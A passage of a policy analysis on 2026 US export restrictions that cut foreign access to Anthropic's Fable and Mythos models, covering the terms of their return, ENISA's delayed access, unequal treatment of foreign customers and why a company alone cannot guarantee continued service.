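| General public, Fable 5 | Available from 9 June | Returned worldwide on 1 July |
| Approved American organisations, Mythos 5 | Access as vetted users | Approved for return on 26 June |
| ENISA, Mythos 5 | Access proposed in late May | Testing it by 10 September, without version 5.1 |
| UK's state AI institute, Mythos | Among the first outside the US to test the original | Reportedly no access to version 5.1 |

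The order was only one cause of ENISA's delay. According to Business Standard, the EU and Anthropic argued for months over the type and scope of access, and the American restrictions then complicated the dispute. Anthropic might also have had its own reasons for keeping version 5.1 from Europe. The company declined to comment.

Anthropic and the US government agreed the terms on which Fable returned. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of significant attempts to defeat their safeguards, and computing power for testing and research. Lutnick wrote that the company had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s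 Fable and Mythos models*. Foreign customers got the model back, but had no part in setting the terms and had to accept the stricter filter.

None of these commitments protects a foreign user from another order. Business Standard's report on ENISA does not mention any such protection. Bove writes that the government could still turn off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit", a risk the company's customers share.

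### Lost service and unequal treatment

The order applied only to foreigners, but for two weeks it affected Americans almost as much. A power company in Ohio lost Mythos along with one in Germany, though only the German company could complain that the order had singled it out. From 26 June the two also differed in practice, because an approved American company could regain access to Mythos.

These complaints call for different remedies. A customer who has lost a service needs a substitute, or enough notice to find one. Anthropic's older models were a partial substitute. Switching to a second American supplier might not have worked, because OpenAI restricted its new model in the same month. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model would have been good enough for the narrow task that alarmed the government. Running the model on a server in the customer's own country would not have helped,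 because the order depended on who the user was, not where the model ran.

The government would have lost little by giving ordinary customers notice. When it tightened its rules on renting chips in November, it gave existing data centres with large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain licences (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic's customers, including hospitals and water companies in friendly countries, got no notice. The government could reply that it believed the danger in Anthropic's case was immediate, whereas the data centres had been serving Chinese companies for some time.

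Unequal treatment would remain even if every foreign customer had a perfect substitute. Washington could address this by holding American and foreign organisations to the same vetting test, or by giving allies a say in when to suspend a model. A list of trusted partners restores the service to those on it, but an ally left off might resent that more than the original order, which treated all foreigners alike.

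Europe's conduct suggests it mostly wanted the service. The EU kept negotiating through the summer and accepted an older version of Mythos, and a Commission spokesman described "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. But the EU gave up nothing by accepting, so this doesn't show it was content with a lower rank. It also had an urgent practical need, because cybersecurity experts feared attackers would use models like Mythos against banks.

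### A promise that a company cannot make

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. It could have promised its foreign customers refunds, early warning of its own decisions, or a legal challenge like the one Microsoft has offered in Europe, but not continued service, because the government could make that illegal within hours.

The US government would therefore have to be a party to any reliable access guarantee, which raises the commitment problem again. The government was divided over models, and later seems to have been divided over renting chips too. According to NDTV, the White House adviser Marc Andreessen said that one group in the administration wanted to spread American AI as widely as possible, while another wanted to hold back the most powerful models. He favoured wide release and said his side was losing.

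Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law. Such a process would make sudden orders less likely. But unless it gave foreign users a right to be heard, it would protect them only as far as their interests matched those of the company or its American customers.

One interruption is too little evidence to estimate how often access would fail. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, whereas in the bargaining example A withdrew access permanently. The order also came three days after the model's release, before most customers could have come to depend on it. An equally short interruption would do more harm once hospitals and ministries had used a model for years.
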